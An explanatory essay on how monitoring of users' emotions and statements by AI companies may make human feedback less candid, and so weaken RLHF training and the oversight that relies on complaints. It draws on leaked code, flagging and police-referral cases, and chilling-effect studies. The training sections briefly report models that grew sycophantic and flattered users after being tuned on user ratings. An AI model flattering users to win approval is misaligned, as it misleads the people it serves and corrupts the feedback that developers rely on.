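# How AI monitoring affects the candour of human feedback and the oversight that depends on it

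## Human feedback as a source of training and oversight

Human feedback is what people convey to a developer, intentionally or not, about an AI system's outputs. Developers train models on it so that the models produce more of what people prefer, and they monitor it for signs that a released product has gone wrong. Both uses depend on people reporting roughly what they think. People may be less candid when they know that software is reading their emotions or flagging their statements for review.

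### One bad answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a failing test, and the fix breaks something else. She can rate the answer, complain to the company that makes the assistant, correct the assistant, swear at it or leave. The company learns something different in each case.

When a consumer user of Anthropic's Claude models presses the thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it, according to the company's help page *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but it may use them once the customer sends feedback. A rating therefore also discloses the conversation, and few people give one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers who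 used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which the researchers attribute to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

A company receives a complaint as a written description, at best with steps to reproduce the fault. Users may also complain publicly. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a public backlash over the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in which several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

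If the programmer types a correction instead, it is stored in the conversation log, and the developer has to search for it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted such messages using an existing scheme: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains the fix, asks for clarification, or, rarely, gives praise. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, most of it negative.

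Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that source code Anthropic accidentally leaked on 31 March 2026 appears to check prompts to Claude Code for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". The code appears to log that the user expressed negativity, possibly only as a count. A developer can also have a language model read the tone of every message. When Nam and colleagues tried this, they found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the share with a thumbs rating. Extreme negativity appeared in roughly 0.2% of turns. In a hand-checked sample, the model's label matched the human one 75% of the time.

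If a user leaves without complaining, the developer sees only a late drop in usage, with no explanation. Leaving is also a poor measure of dissatisfaction. In the Google data, the correlation between a user's average sentiment and whether they returned in the following weeks was only 0.15.

The rating, the complaint and the correction are *explicit feedback*, which a person gives on purpose. The swearing, the departure and a request rephrased without comment are *implicit feedback*, which the developer infers from behaviour. Usage varies, and Liu and colleagues call all the feedback they found in the logs implicit, including corrections, because nobody had asked for it. Classifying feedback by the person's purpose is more useful for studying candour, because someone who sends a rating knows that she is telling the developer something and can adjust what she says. Someone who swears at a screen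 usually doesn't think of it as feedback until she learns that the developer also treats swearing as data.

### How ratings become behaviour

Developers train on human judgements because they have no formula for a good answer. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the problem, nobody can write down human preferences precisely enough for a computer to optimise, so preference data serves as a proxy. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns that proxy into a training target. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Then came the part that gives RLHF its name:

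1. *Collect comparisons.* The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors rank them.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A second model learns to score answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. *Train against it.* The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model towards higher scores.

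Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons. The gains were large. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But in step 3 the reward model takes the contractors' place, and it is trained only on the preferences they reported. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. If a contractor thought one thing and clicked another, the reward model was trained on the click.

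Companies now combine this method with others, such as AI feedback, in which a model judges outputs in place of a person. In an early case, described in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 itself to check whether outputs broke a set of written rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers AI feedback as part of its chapter on RLHF. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training data generated by other models and later training towards a written constitution. It also describes paid crowd workers who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

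The other addition is feedback from live products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals from many sources. These include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had added in an update it soon withdrew because the model flattered users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the software company Cursor, describes a coding model trained on users' responses to the version they are currently using. A new version can come out as often as every five hours, so a user's irritated reply can affect the model the same day. In one test, the updated model drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

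*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives reason to doubt that AI judges are good enough to make human frankness less important for training. In the study, models revised flawed answers, once with the user's feedback and once without. On problems from real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed answers from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. A strong AI judge then compared the two revisions in the cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's.

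Those percentages are less reliable than they look. The judge could declare a tie, so a miss need not mean that it preferred the wrong answer. An AI also decided which answers counted as fixed, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a more controlled version, the researchers planted errors in good answers, so they knew what a fix had to repair. Agreement rose to 0.81, and the judge still failed to pick the corrected answer in 45% of the larger model's cases. An AI judge tends to miss the errors that a similar AI could not repair unaided, so a user who points one out supplies information that the system lacks.

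### Annotators and users

Most of the comparisons in RLHF come from paid annotators. A company selects and trains them, gives them guidelines and shows them two answers side by side. They know that their job is to judge the answers. Ordinary users are trying to finish a task of their own. They follow no guidelines, see one answer at a time and mostly give no feedback.

Two research groups at Meta drew different conclusions from this contrast. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators represent the public poorly because real users have goals and values that expert guidelines miss. They trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user, as about one in a thousand does. When they gave that prediction substantial weight in training, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but the model's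 tone grew bubblier and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, kept trained annotators as the main source of reward for Meta's social chat characters because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the five user signals they tried, they used two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and only to help choose training examples. They rejected the others, including thumbs-down marks and written feedback.

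Users who give candid feedback can still judge responses badly. Han and colleagues found that people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the refusal is appropriate. In one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, some of the praise came from people encouraging a model to break its own rules. These reactions may be sincere, but a developer who wants safe behaviour still has to weigh them against other evidence. This problem is separate from people hiding what they think.

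Annotators and users have different reasons to be less than frank, so findings about one group may not hold for the other. An annotator answers to whoever pays for the work and checks it. A user has an account, a history of conversations and perhaps an employer who bought the licence.

### Complaints as an oversight signal

An *oversight signal* is any information that developers or regulators use to learn whether an AI system behaves as it should. Much of this information comes from tests before release, but complaints and corrections reveal some problems that tests miss. The trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026 is a well-documented example.

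Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reported problems to three changes. One of them, made on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, because users had found the tool so slow that it seemed frozen. Users then reported that it felt less intelligent. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it, so their behaviour alone might have suggested that they were content. Anthropic acted on the complaints instead and reversed the change on 7 April.

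The second fault was harder to find. A change on 26 March was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The third change, an instruction to write more briefly, had also passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic says the people who used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples online "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

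Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. At first the company could not tell these reports from ordinary complaints. It opened an investigation in late August because the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and it found three infrastructure bugs. If some of those users had kept quiet, the company would presumably have taken longer to notice the increase. This is the company's own account, and thanking customers is easy. Still, it had little to gain by admitting that its tests had failed, and it had made a similar admission the year before.

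When users give no feedback, engineers miss their judgment of the response and also have less access to the conversation itself. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes from the same postmortem, Anthropic explains that its privacy controls restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback.

Complaints do have a blind spot. They catch faults that annoy people, and a fault that pleases them, such as flattery, may draw few.

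### Candour and its failures

*Candour* is the match between what a person thinks of an AI's output and what the person reports about it. A candid report can still be mistaken. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer she does not understand, or happy with one that is subtly wrong. In both cases, she is candid if she reports the reaction she had.

Feedback can fail to reflect what people think because some of them stay silent. A programmer may think an answer is bad, consider saying so, and decide against it. Most missing feedback comes from people who are just busy, but silence biases the ratings when whether people speak depends on what they would have said. If dissatisfied users stay quiet more often than satisfied ones, the product looks better than it is. When both groups stay quiet equally often, the developer has less data but the balance of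 ratings is unchanged.

A person giving feedback may send a false report, such as a thumbs-up for an answer she thinks is poor or a mild complaint about one she thinks is dangerous. Careless clicks also produce false reports, but these errors are not consistently in one direction, so they tend to cancel out in a large sample. *Directed misreporting* is biased in one direction, for example towards praise, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

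Masked emotion is subtler because every word she writes may be true. She asks for the same fix again in an even, polite sentence and deletes the line that showed how angry she was. Psychologists call hiding the outward signs of emotion *expressive suppression*. It matters wherever a developer relies on *affect monitoring*, the automated inference of a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or body signals. In the Google study, about three quarters of all turns counted as neutral, and a masked message would be counted among them with nothing to distinguish it.

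### From monitoring to a changed model

Monitoring can damage training or oversight by making people less candid only if five things happen in order. First, a company monitors emotions or flags statements (*flagging* is the automated marking of a statement for review, restriction or referral to a third party). Second, people become aware of it. Third, they express themselves differently as a result. Fourth, the data that the developer collects changes. Fifth, the changed data alters a model or a decision.

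Claude Code appears to check users' messages for profanity, which makes it a test case for how monitoring affects candour. Before its code leaked, users who had not heard of the check could not have adjusted to it. Some learned of it after the leak, but whether they now swear less is an open question. If they do, the log will record less frustration than users feel. The effect on training and oversight is also uncertain. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leaked code, told Scientific American that the signal tracks whether frustration rises or falls between releases and does not change the model's responses. If he is right, politer users could lead Anthropic to misjudge a release, but they would not directly retrain the model.

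Nie and colleagues did not use thumbs-down marks as a training signal for Meta's social characters, so a user who withholds one has little direct effect on training. Withholding it could still have an indirect effect, because the researchers changed the questions they asked annotators over time in response to feedback from the live product.

The effect of monitoring also shrinks at each step, because only some users know about it and only some of those change what they write. If half of all users know about a monitor and one in five of those writes differently because of it, the data changes for one user in ten. That could be negligible, but it could be serious if the users who hold back are the ones with the most alarming things to report.

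Awareness is an unusual link because it doesn't require actual monitoring. A person who wrongly believes that a company monitors her mood may hold back just as much as someone who is right. The company can't then solve the problem by turning off monitoring, because the cause is a rumour.

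## What AI systems monitor and how much users know about it

Companies monitor the emotions and statements of people who use consumer AI products. They infer emotions to learn how a product is doing or how people relate to it, and they flag statements that seem dangerous. The public has learned about both practices mainly from an accidental leak, a few research papers, police records and policy documents that hardly anyone opens.

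### The word list in Claude Code

Anthropic exposed the source code of its coding assistant on 31 March 2026. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026) described the leak the same day. Anthropic had mistakenly published the program with a .map file, which lets developers turn compressed code back into readable source. It withdrew the package, but other people had already copied the roughly 512,000 lines.

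The frustration check is a regular expression, a fixed pattern for searching text. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2026), a technology news site, gives the whole pattern and credits Kim's blog. The pattern includes abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", stronger swearing, the single words "horrible" and "awful", and phrases such as "piece of junk", "screw this" and "damn it". The reader got this text by asking Claude, which is an unreliable way to establish a fact, but it does contain both phrases that Scientific American quoted from the leaked code, "so frustrating" and "this sucks".

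If the transcription is right, the check is a crude measure of emotion. A programmer triggers it by mentioning "an awful lot of files" or swearing at her own code, but not by writing "you have now deleted the same function three times", even though she may be angrier when she writes that. Kim told Scientific American that the choice was based on cost. Matching words is practically free, while having a language model read every prompt would be expensive at Claude Code's scale.

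Kim described what the program appears to log as "just a product health metric" for comparing releases. That is plausible, but the leaked code is for the program on the user's computer, so outsiders can see that the program makes a record but not what Anthropic does with it afterwards. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worries about how the data could be used later. She told the magazine that, however simple the detector, "how you use that information is a separate governance question". Companies running older internet platforms used small behavioural cues to decide what people saw and how to categorise them. Nobody has shown that Anthropic reused its frustration data like this. But a company that measures irritation could easily start training on it, and Cursor already trains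 its coding model on how users respond.

### Emotion classifiers in ChatGPT

A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can detect feelings that no word list covers. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. They looked for affective cues, meaning signs of empathy, affection or support, and compared the results with users' survey answers about how they felt towards ChatGPT. The vast majority of conversations contained no such cues. Emotional conversation made up a large share of use for only a small group of the heaviest voice-mode users, and this group was also more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

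No person read the conversations. The software returned only the classifiers' labels and kept none of the text. That prevents employees from reading what users wrote, but it may not reassure someone who objects to software inferring her feelings at all. The researchers warn that their classifiers are imperfect and may miss nuance. The study covered only English conversations with people in the United States. The researchers were also looking for attachment, so the study gives little idea of how often people are annoyed with ChatGPT, which is what a developer would most want to know from feedback.

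Speech gives a monitor more information than text does. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that a recording carries stress, hesitation and emotional state along with the words. OpenAI keeps voice clips for as long as the chat stays in the user's history. Christakis, a law professor who studied mainly text chats, asks whether human reviewers can listen to such recordings but does not answer the question.

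### From a flag to the police

Flagging is more about what people say than how they feel, and it can end with a stranger reading the conversation. The process starts with software. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic says in its public documentation that it runs specialised classifiers that look for particular kinds of policy violation in real time.

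Staff then review some of what the software flags. Christakis compared the published policies and interfaces of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Google warns users of this in the chat interface. A reviewed chat can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes it, and a safety score may stay on file for seven years.

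The company may also act against the account. In August 2026 a Claude user wrote that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic banned him. The company also notified the San Francisco police, but took from Friday afternoon until Tuesday morning to do so. The man told a reporter he had been joking, and by early September nobody had charged him.

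Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to make such reports. The version in force since 10 September, quoted in Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), lets the company share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". When a government asks for user data, Anthropic generally insists on valid legal process, except in emergencies involving imminent death or physical harm. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company also reports that, "where appropriate", it gave authorities and industry partners intelligence from the organised misuse operations it disrupted.

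OpenAI also makes referrals. In August 2026, its automated system detected a Florida man's detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, and a report to the FBI led to his arrest, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). This entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be inaccurate.

### The Florida arrest

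The case that drew the most attention to flagging came a few weeks later. According to the arrest report, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. They said her statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, which contacted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism.

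All of this comes from the police and the courts. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when Constantin wrote about it on 5 October. Tech Times UK says that the company's general documentation resembles the process in the arrest report, but that Anthropic has not confirmed which safeguards caught these messages or whether it used its emergency exception. "Key phrases" may be an investigator's simplification, since the company describes classifiers. Anthropic did give confirmation for the August threat against Amodei. Brinsa reports that a company spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, "This is our safeguards process working as intended".

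The woman later told investigators that she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her chats. If so, she wrote candidly because she was unaware of the monitoring. The sheriff publicly warned other users that "you are never truly anonymous."

### Whether companies should flag

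The argument for flagging is that a chatbot company may be the only party who knows what someone is planning. Wilkins recalls the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The attacker had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan it, and OpenAI had flagged her chats for human review months earlier. In a California lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account over suspected "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and had a human team review it the next day, but never warned the people he named in his chats. In both cases the software detected something and the failure came afterwards, so they are a stronger argument for referring serious threats than for scanning more text.

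Cases like these come to light because somebody was hurt or felt in danger. They don't show how many flagged chats come from people who would never harm anyone, and without that number it is hard to say how much intrusion it takes to prevent each attack.

The privacy objection is partly about that missing information. Brinsa objects that Anthropic publishes no threshold for a referral and no account of who decides or what happens to flagged conversations that fall short. He does not argue that it should have kept quiet about either threat. Outsiders also have trouble counting the referrals. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the Florida chat as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. Police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard and described in The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic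 Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) contain at least nine reports by Anthropic in San Francisco alone during the year, five of them about threats in Claude conversations or customer support chats.

In all five cases, Anthropic gave police identifying details about the user, sometimes when its own staff doubted the threat. After a user threatened in July to bomb the company's headquarters, an Anthropic analyst told police that he did not consider the threat credible, but the company still supplied an email address, a phone number and a billing address. In the August case, it refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy, according to The American Prospect. This keeps the conversation private, but it also means police cannot check for themselves whether the man was joking. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior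 over time through a person-of-interest process", so a remark may count against someone later even if it leads to nothing at first.

One of the five reports began as a complaint about glitches in Claude Code. In June, an angry customer in Oklahoma who had spent more than $1,000 on it wanted a refund and could not reach a human. He wrote in the support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma, but its security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and thought the threat was believable. The man later told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do", and he still uses Claude.

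Anthropic reported him for the threat, and a complaint about glitches would not have brought in the police. Users who hear about the case secondhand may miss that distinction. If they think the company reports angry customers, some may tone down complaints that contain no threat.

### What providers may do with chats

Police referrals are rare compared with the ordinary uses that companies allow themselves. Christakis collected the providers' policies, help pages and settings screens in February 2026. His findings show what the companies have told users they may do, since he did not audit what they do internally.

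| Service | Training on consumer chats | What opting out leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | Generally on while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | The exclusion holds only if the user sends no feedback, and chats no longer stay in the history |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | Anthropic may still use flagged chats to improve its safety models |
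| Grok | On by default | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets X and xAI train on the conversation |
| DeepSeek | Allowed by the policy, with no clear statement of the default | The policy mentions an opt-out but does not clearly explain how to use it |

The rule about thumbs ratings matters most for feedback. If a user who has opted out of training marks an answer as bad, she shares the conversation she meant to withhold. On Grok, the warning appears on a help page but not on the opt-out screen. Once she finds out, she has a reason to stop rating answers that is unrelated to their quality. Losing these users' ratings biases the feedback if privacy-minded people are harsher critics than others or use chatbots for more sensitive problems.

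When a classifier flags a Claude conversation, Anthropic may also use it to train the models that detect harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training. If people start to avoid alarming language, they would therefore change both the number of flags and the examples that future classifiers learn from.

### What users know

Few users seem to know much of this. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, published in August 2026, 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo also asked whether people knew six facts about how providers store, review and disclose chats. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of the six. Because one of the six was that employees can review chats, at least 43% were unaware of human review. Among people who described themselves as active AI users, a third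 knew none of the six.

DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and used the write-up to promote its own chatbot service, so it gains from a finding that people are uninformed. Its method was reasonable for a commercial poll. It surveyed 1,944 US adults through an online panel in June, with quotas for age, gender and region, and reported the results unweighted. The sample included people who don't use AI, who have less reason to know such things. The published questions did not cover emotion detection or companies contacting the police on their own initiative, and someone who knows about subpoenas might not know that a provider may report them without one.

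Before that survey, Christakis wrote that the evidence on users' expectations was thin and that he had found no large, nationally representative study of what people think happens to their chats. In a British study he cites, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, which is broadly consistent with DuckDuckGo's findings.

Many users know little about monitoring, and many confide in chatbots. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, a parent, a doctor or someone else they trusted. The figure rose to 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Some people know the risks and confide anyway, perhaps because they don't feel judged by a chatbot or because they think nobody will bother to read their chats.

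### Sudden changes in awareness

A monitor can't deter users who have never heard of it. A company could run a frustration check for years and still get candid messages, then lose some of that candour in a week because of a news story about it. The check in Claude Code was the same the day after the leak as the day before, but more people knew about it.

If one in five people who know about a monitor write differently, a leak that raises awareness from 5% to 50% of users would raise the share who write differently from 1% to 10%. A developer who compares complaints from before and after the leak may mistake users' caution for an improvement in the product. The one-in-five figure is invented. How strongly people really react to learning of surveillance is a separate question, but any sizeable reaction would produce a jump.

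News also reaches users unevenly. Coverage of the leaked code was most likely to reach programmers, whose bug reports Claude Code depends on. The Florida arrest had a broader audience, and people could easily infer more from it than the facts support. As Tech Times UK cautions, the case does not establish that Claude routinely reports private conversations to the police.

A disclosure rule could change awareness more evenly. Christakis recommends a standard notice in every chatbot's interface that humans may review chats and, where feasible, a message to users when the company escalates a conversation for review. The standard notice would inform millions of people at once. Anyone who had assumed that employees read everything might become less guarded on learning that they read only a selection. Christakis thinks uncertainty leads some users to censor themselves and others to reveal too much,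 and he expects clearer rules to help both groups. The escalation message would reach far fewer people, but they would include those who had just written something alarming, and some of them would probably write more carefully afterwards.

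## Fear of consequences and self-censorship

People who learn that someone may be watching them sometimes stop doing things they have a right to do, such as reading about a subject or stating an opinion. Legal scholars call this a *chilling effect*. The evidence comes mostly from websites and surveys, and much of it concerns government monitoring. Much of it also dates from after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how widely the agency monitored the internet.

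### Fear and conformity

In 2022, Büchi, Festic and Latzer published an influential model of how *dataveillance*, the automated and continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online, leads them to hold back. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) sets out the model's steps. First, something draws a person's attention to surveillance, such as a data scandal in the news or an everyday reminder like a cookie notice. The person then feels more closely watched and starts to expect that their online activity could hurt them, especially when the subject is sensitive, although they can't say how. They become less willing to search, speak or disclose information, and eventually they do less of it.

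The model builds on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1978 description of chilling as a form of deterrence, in which people keep quiet because they fear punishment. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Penney calls this view narrow and empirically weak. He argues that people under surveillance mostly conform, saying and doing what they think is socially acceptable, so chilling produces conventional speech as well as silence.

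The two accounts predict different damage to feedback. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot gave her dangerous advice about her medication. If she fears putting her health problems on file, she may not complain at all. This is *selective silence*, in which people withhold feedback because of its content. If she conforms, she may write politely that the answer could have been clearer, and the developer receives a report that is much too mild.

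Some evidence suggests that people conform when they are watched. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, the computer scientist Saha (2025) describes one of his own studies, whose participants knew that researchers were monitoring their social media. Some posted less often, expressed less emotion and tried to use more "appropriate" language. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), which is about people who share a chatbot account, cites research finding that programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub take more care over the notes they attach to their changes because other people can read them. Fear of punishment is unlikely to explain this extra care.

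### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) asked whether Snowden's revelations had put people off reading about terrorism. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He added up the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled more than 81 million. He also had 415 online workers rate how sensitive each subject was.

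Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after:

*views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after June 2013 + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error*

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden change that month, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. If the revelations deterred readers, β₂ should be negative, and β₃ should also be negative if that effect grew over time.

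The article on Hamas distorted the first estimates because its views soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. After excluding that article, Penney found an immediate drop of 693,617 monthly views, or just under 25%. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month, but after June 2013 they shrank by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, so the revelations could account for about 10 percentage points of the immediate drop.

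Penney also looked at articles that people should have no reason to worry about viewing. Views of 30 of the more sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26%, while views of articles on infrastructure, such as the one on bridges, fell by 2%. Views of articles about domestic security agencies also fell less than views of the terrorism articles, but the size of the difference is less clear. They fell by 19% in one version of the analysis, which was not statistically significant, and by only 7% after a correction for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other.

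Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker did a similar study of Google searches. Their first version covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, and independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later version, which had 523,340 observations from 41 countries and found fewer searches both for terms that might interest a government and for personally sensitive terms. Penney puts the fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms at 5%.

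It is unclear which countries the decline affected. The abstract describes a decline across countries, but StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, describes the results as a small but definite change in the United States and none elsewhere. Fewer Google searches also don't prove that people stopped looking. Tucker acknowledges in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that the data can't show whether users abroad also switched to non-US search engines. A separate study, which Festic and colleagues list, found that use of the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo rose sharply from June 2013. A chatbot user who distrusts the thumbs-down button might likewise complain on a public forum instead, where the developer could still see it.

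### Whether the news had simply moved on

People read more about terrorism when it is in the news. The Boston Marathon bombing happened on 15 April 2013, less than two months before the first Snowden stories, so readers may have lost interest in the subject by June even if they did not feel watched.

The US Justice Department had an interest in pressing this objection, because Penney was giving evidence for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in a lawsuit against the NSA. The department hired a statistician, Alan J. Salzberg, to review Penney's work. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he found that monthly views peaked before May 2013 for 35 of the 48 articles, and in May for only two. Without the Hamas page, total views peaked in April, the month of the bombing. They had also fallen in the summer of 2012, a year before the revelations, and Penney's equation has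 no seasonal term. Salzberg added figures for 2015 to 2018 and saw no long-term decline from the level before June 2013.

He also makes a poor objection, that only half of the monthly totals lie inside the 95% confidence band around Penney's trend lines when about 95% should. A confidence band around a trend normally describes uncertainty about the trend itself, so many individual months can fall outside it even when the model is sound.

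Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that view counts for single articles are too noisy for their peaks to mean much. Salzberg had singled out the pages on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which the raters considered among the least sensitive in the set. The four most sensitive pages were on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, and views of all four dropped in June. Penney also compared models that put the break in March, April, May or June, and argued that the comparison disproves the bombing explanation.

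Penney's choice of pages supports his argument less than it seems to. In April, the Boston bombers used improvised explosive devices, and two days later a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas. That news made at least two of the most sensitive pages popular. Penney replaced the April figure for ammonium nitrate, which was almost three times the average of the months on either side, and still found a fall from June. But even if June is the best place for the break, that shows only when the pages lost readers, not why.

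The Google results are harder to attribute to fading interest in a bombing in the news, because searches that would merely embarrass someone in front of a friend also declined. Both studies make a chilling effect plausible, but the Wikipedia figures are an unreliable measure of its size.

### A randomised study in Switzerland

News events are less likely to confound experiments because all the participants live through the same events. Festic and colleagues recruited a representative sample of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and analysed data from 827 of them. Every three days for six weeks, each participant received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, 19 in all. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned surveillance, and otherwise got one on the same topic that didn't. For example, one article reported a new abortion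 ban in some US states, while the surveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them.

The participants thought the study was about reading news online. After each article, they rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic. They could also search for sensitive information about it and paste in a link, or say that they weren't comfortable doing so. For some topics, they either answered a personal question, such as whether they were vaccinated against COVID, or declined to. The researchers dropped two topics for which the surveillance version had not made people feel more watched.

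| Outcome | Same person, after reading about surveillance | People who read about it more often, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with sharing an opinion, from 1 to 5 | 0.17 points lower | No significant difference |
| Searching for sensitive information | Odds 13% lower | Somewhat less likely |
| Answering a personal question | Odds 23% lower | No significant difference |

These effects are small. A 13% reduction in the odds would lower someone's chance of going ahead with a search from 80% to about 78%.

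The weak results between people provide limited evidence because exposure varied little. Everyone had the same 70% chance of reading about surveillance at each prompt, so most people read about it around 13 times out of 19. For opinions, the estimated difference between constant exposure and none was 0.42 points, which is larger than the effect within a person but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore shows that people react in the moment, but not whether repeated reminders have a cumulative effect.

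A feeling of being watched also may not have caused the reaction, since that feeling rose by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Some surveillance articles, such as the one about period-tracking apps, described a specific danger, and a reader could become wary of discussing that topic without feeling more watched in general.

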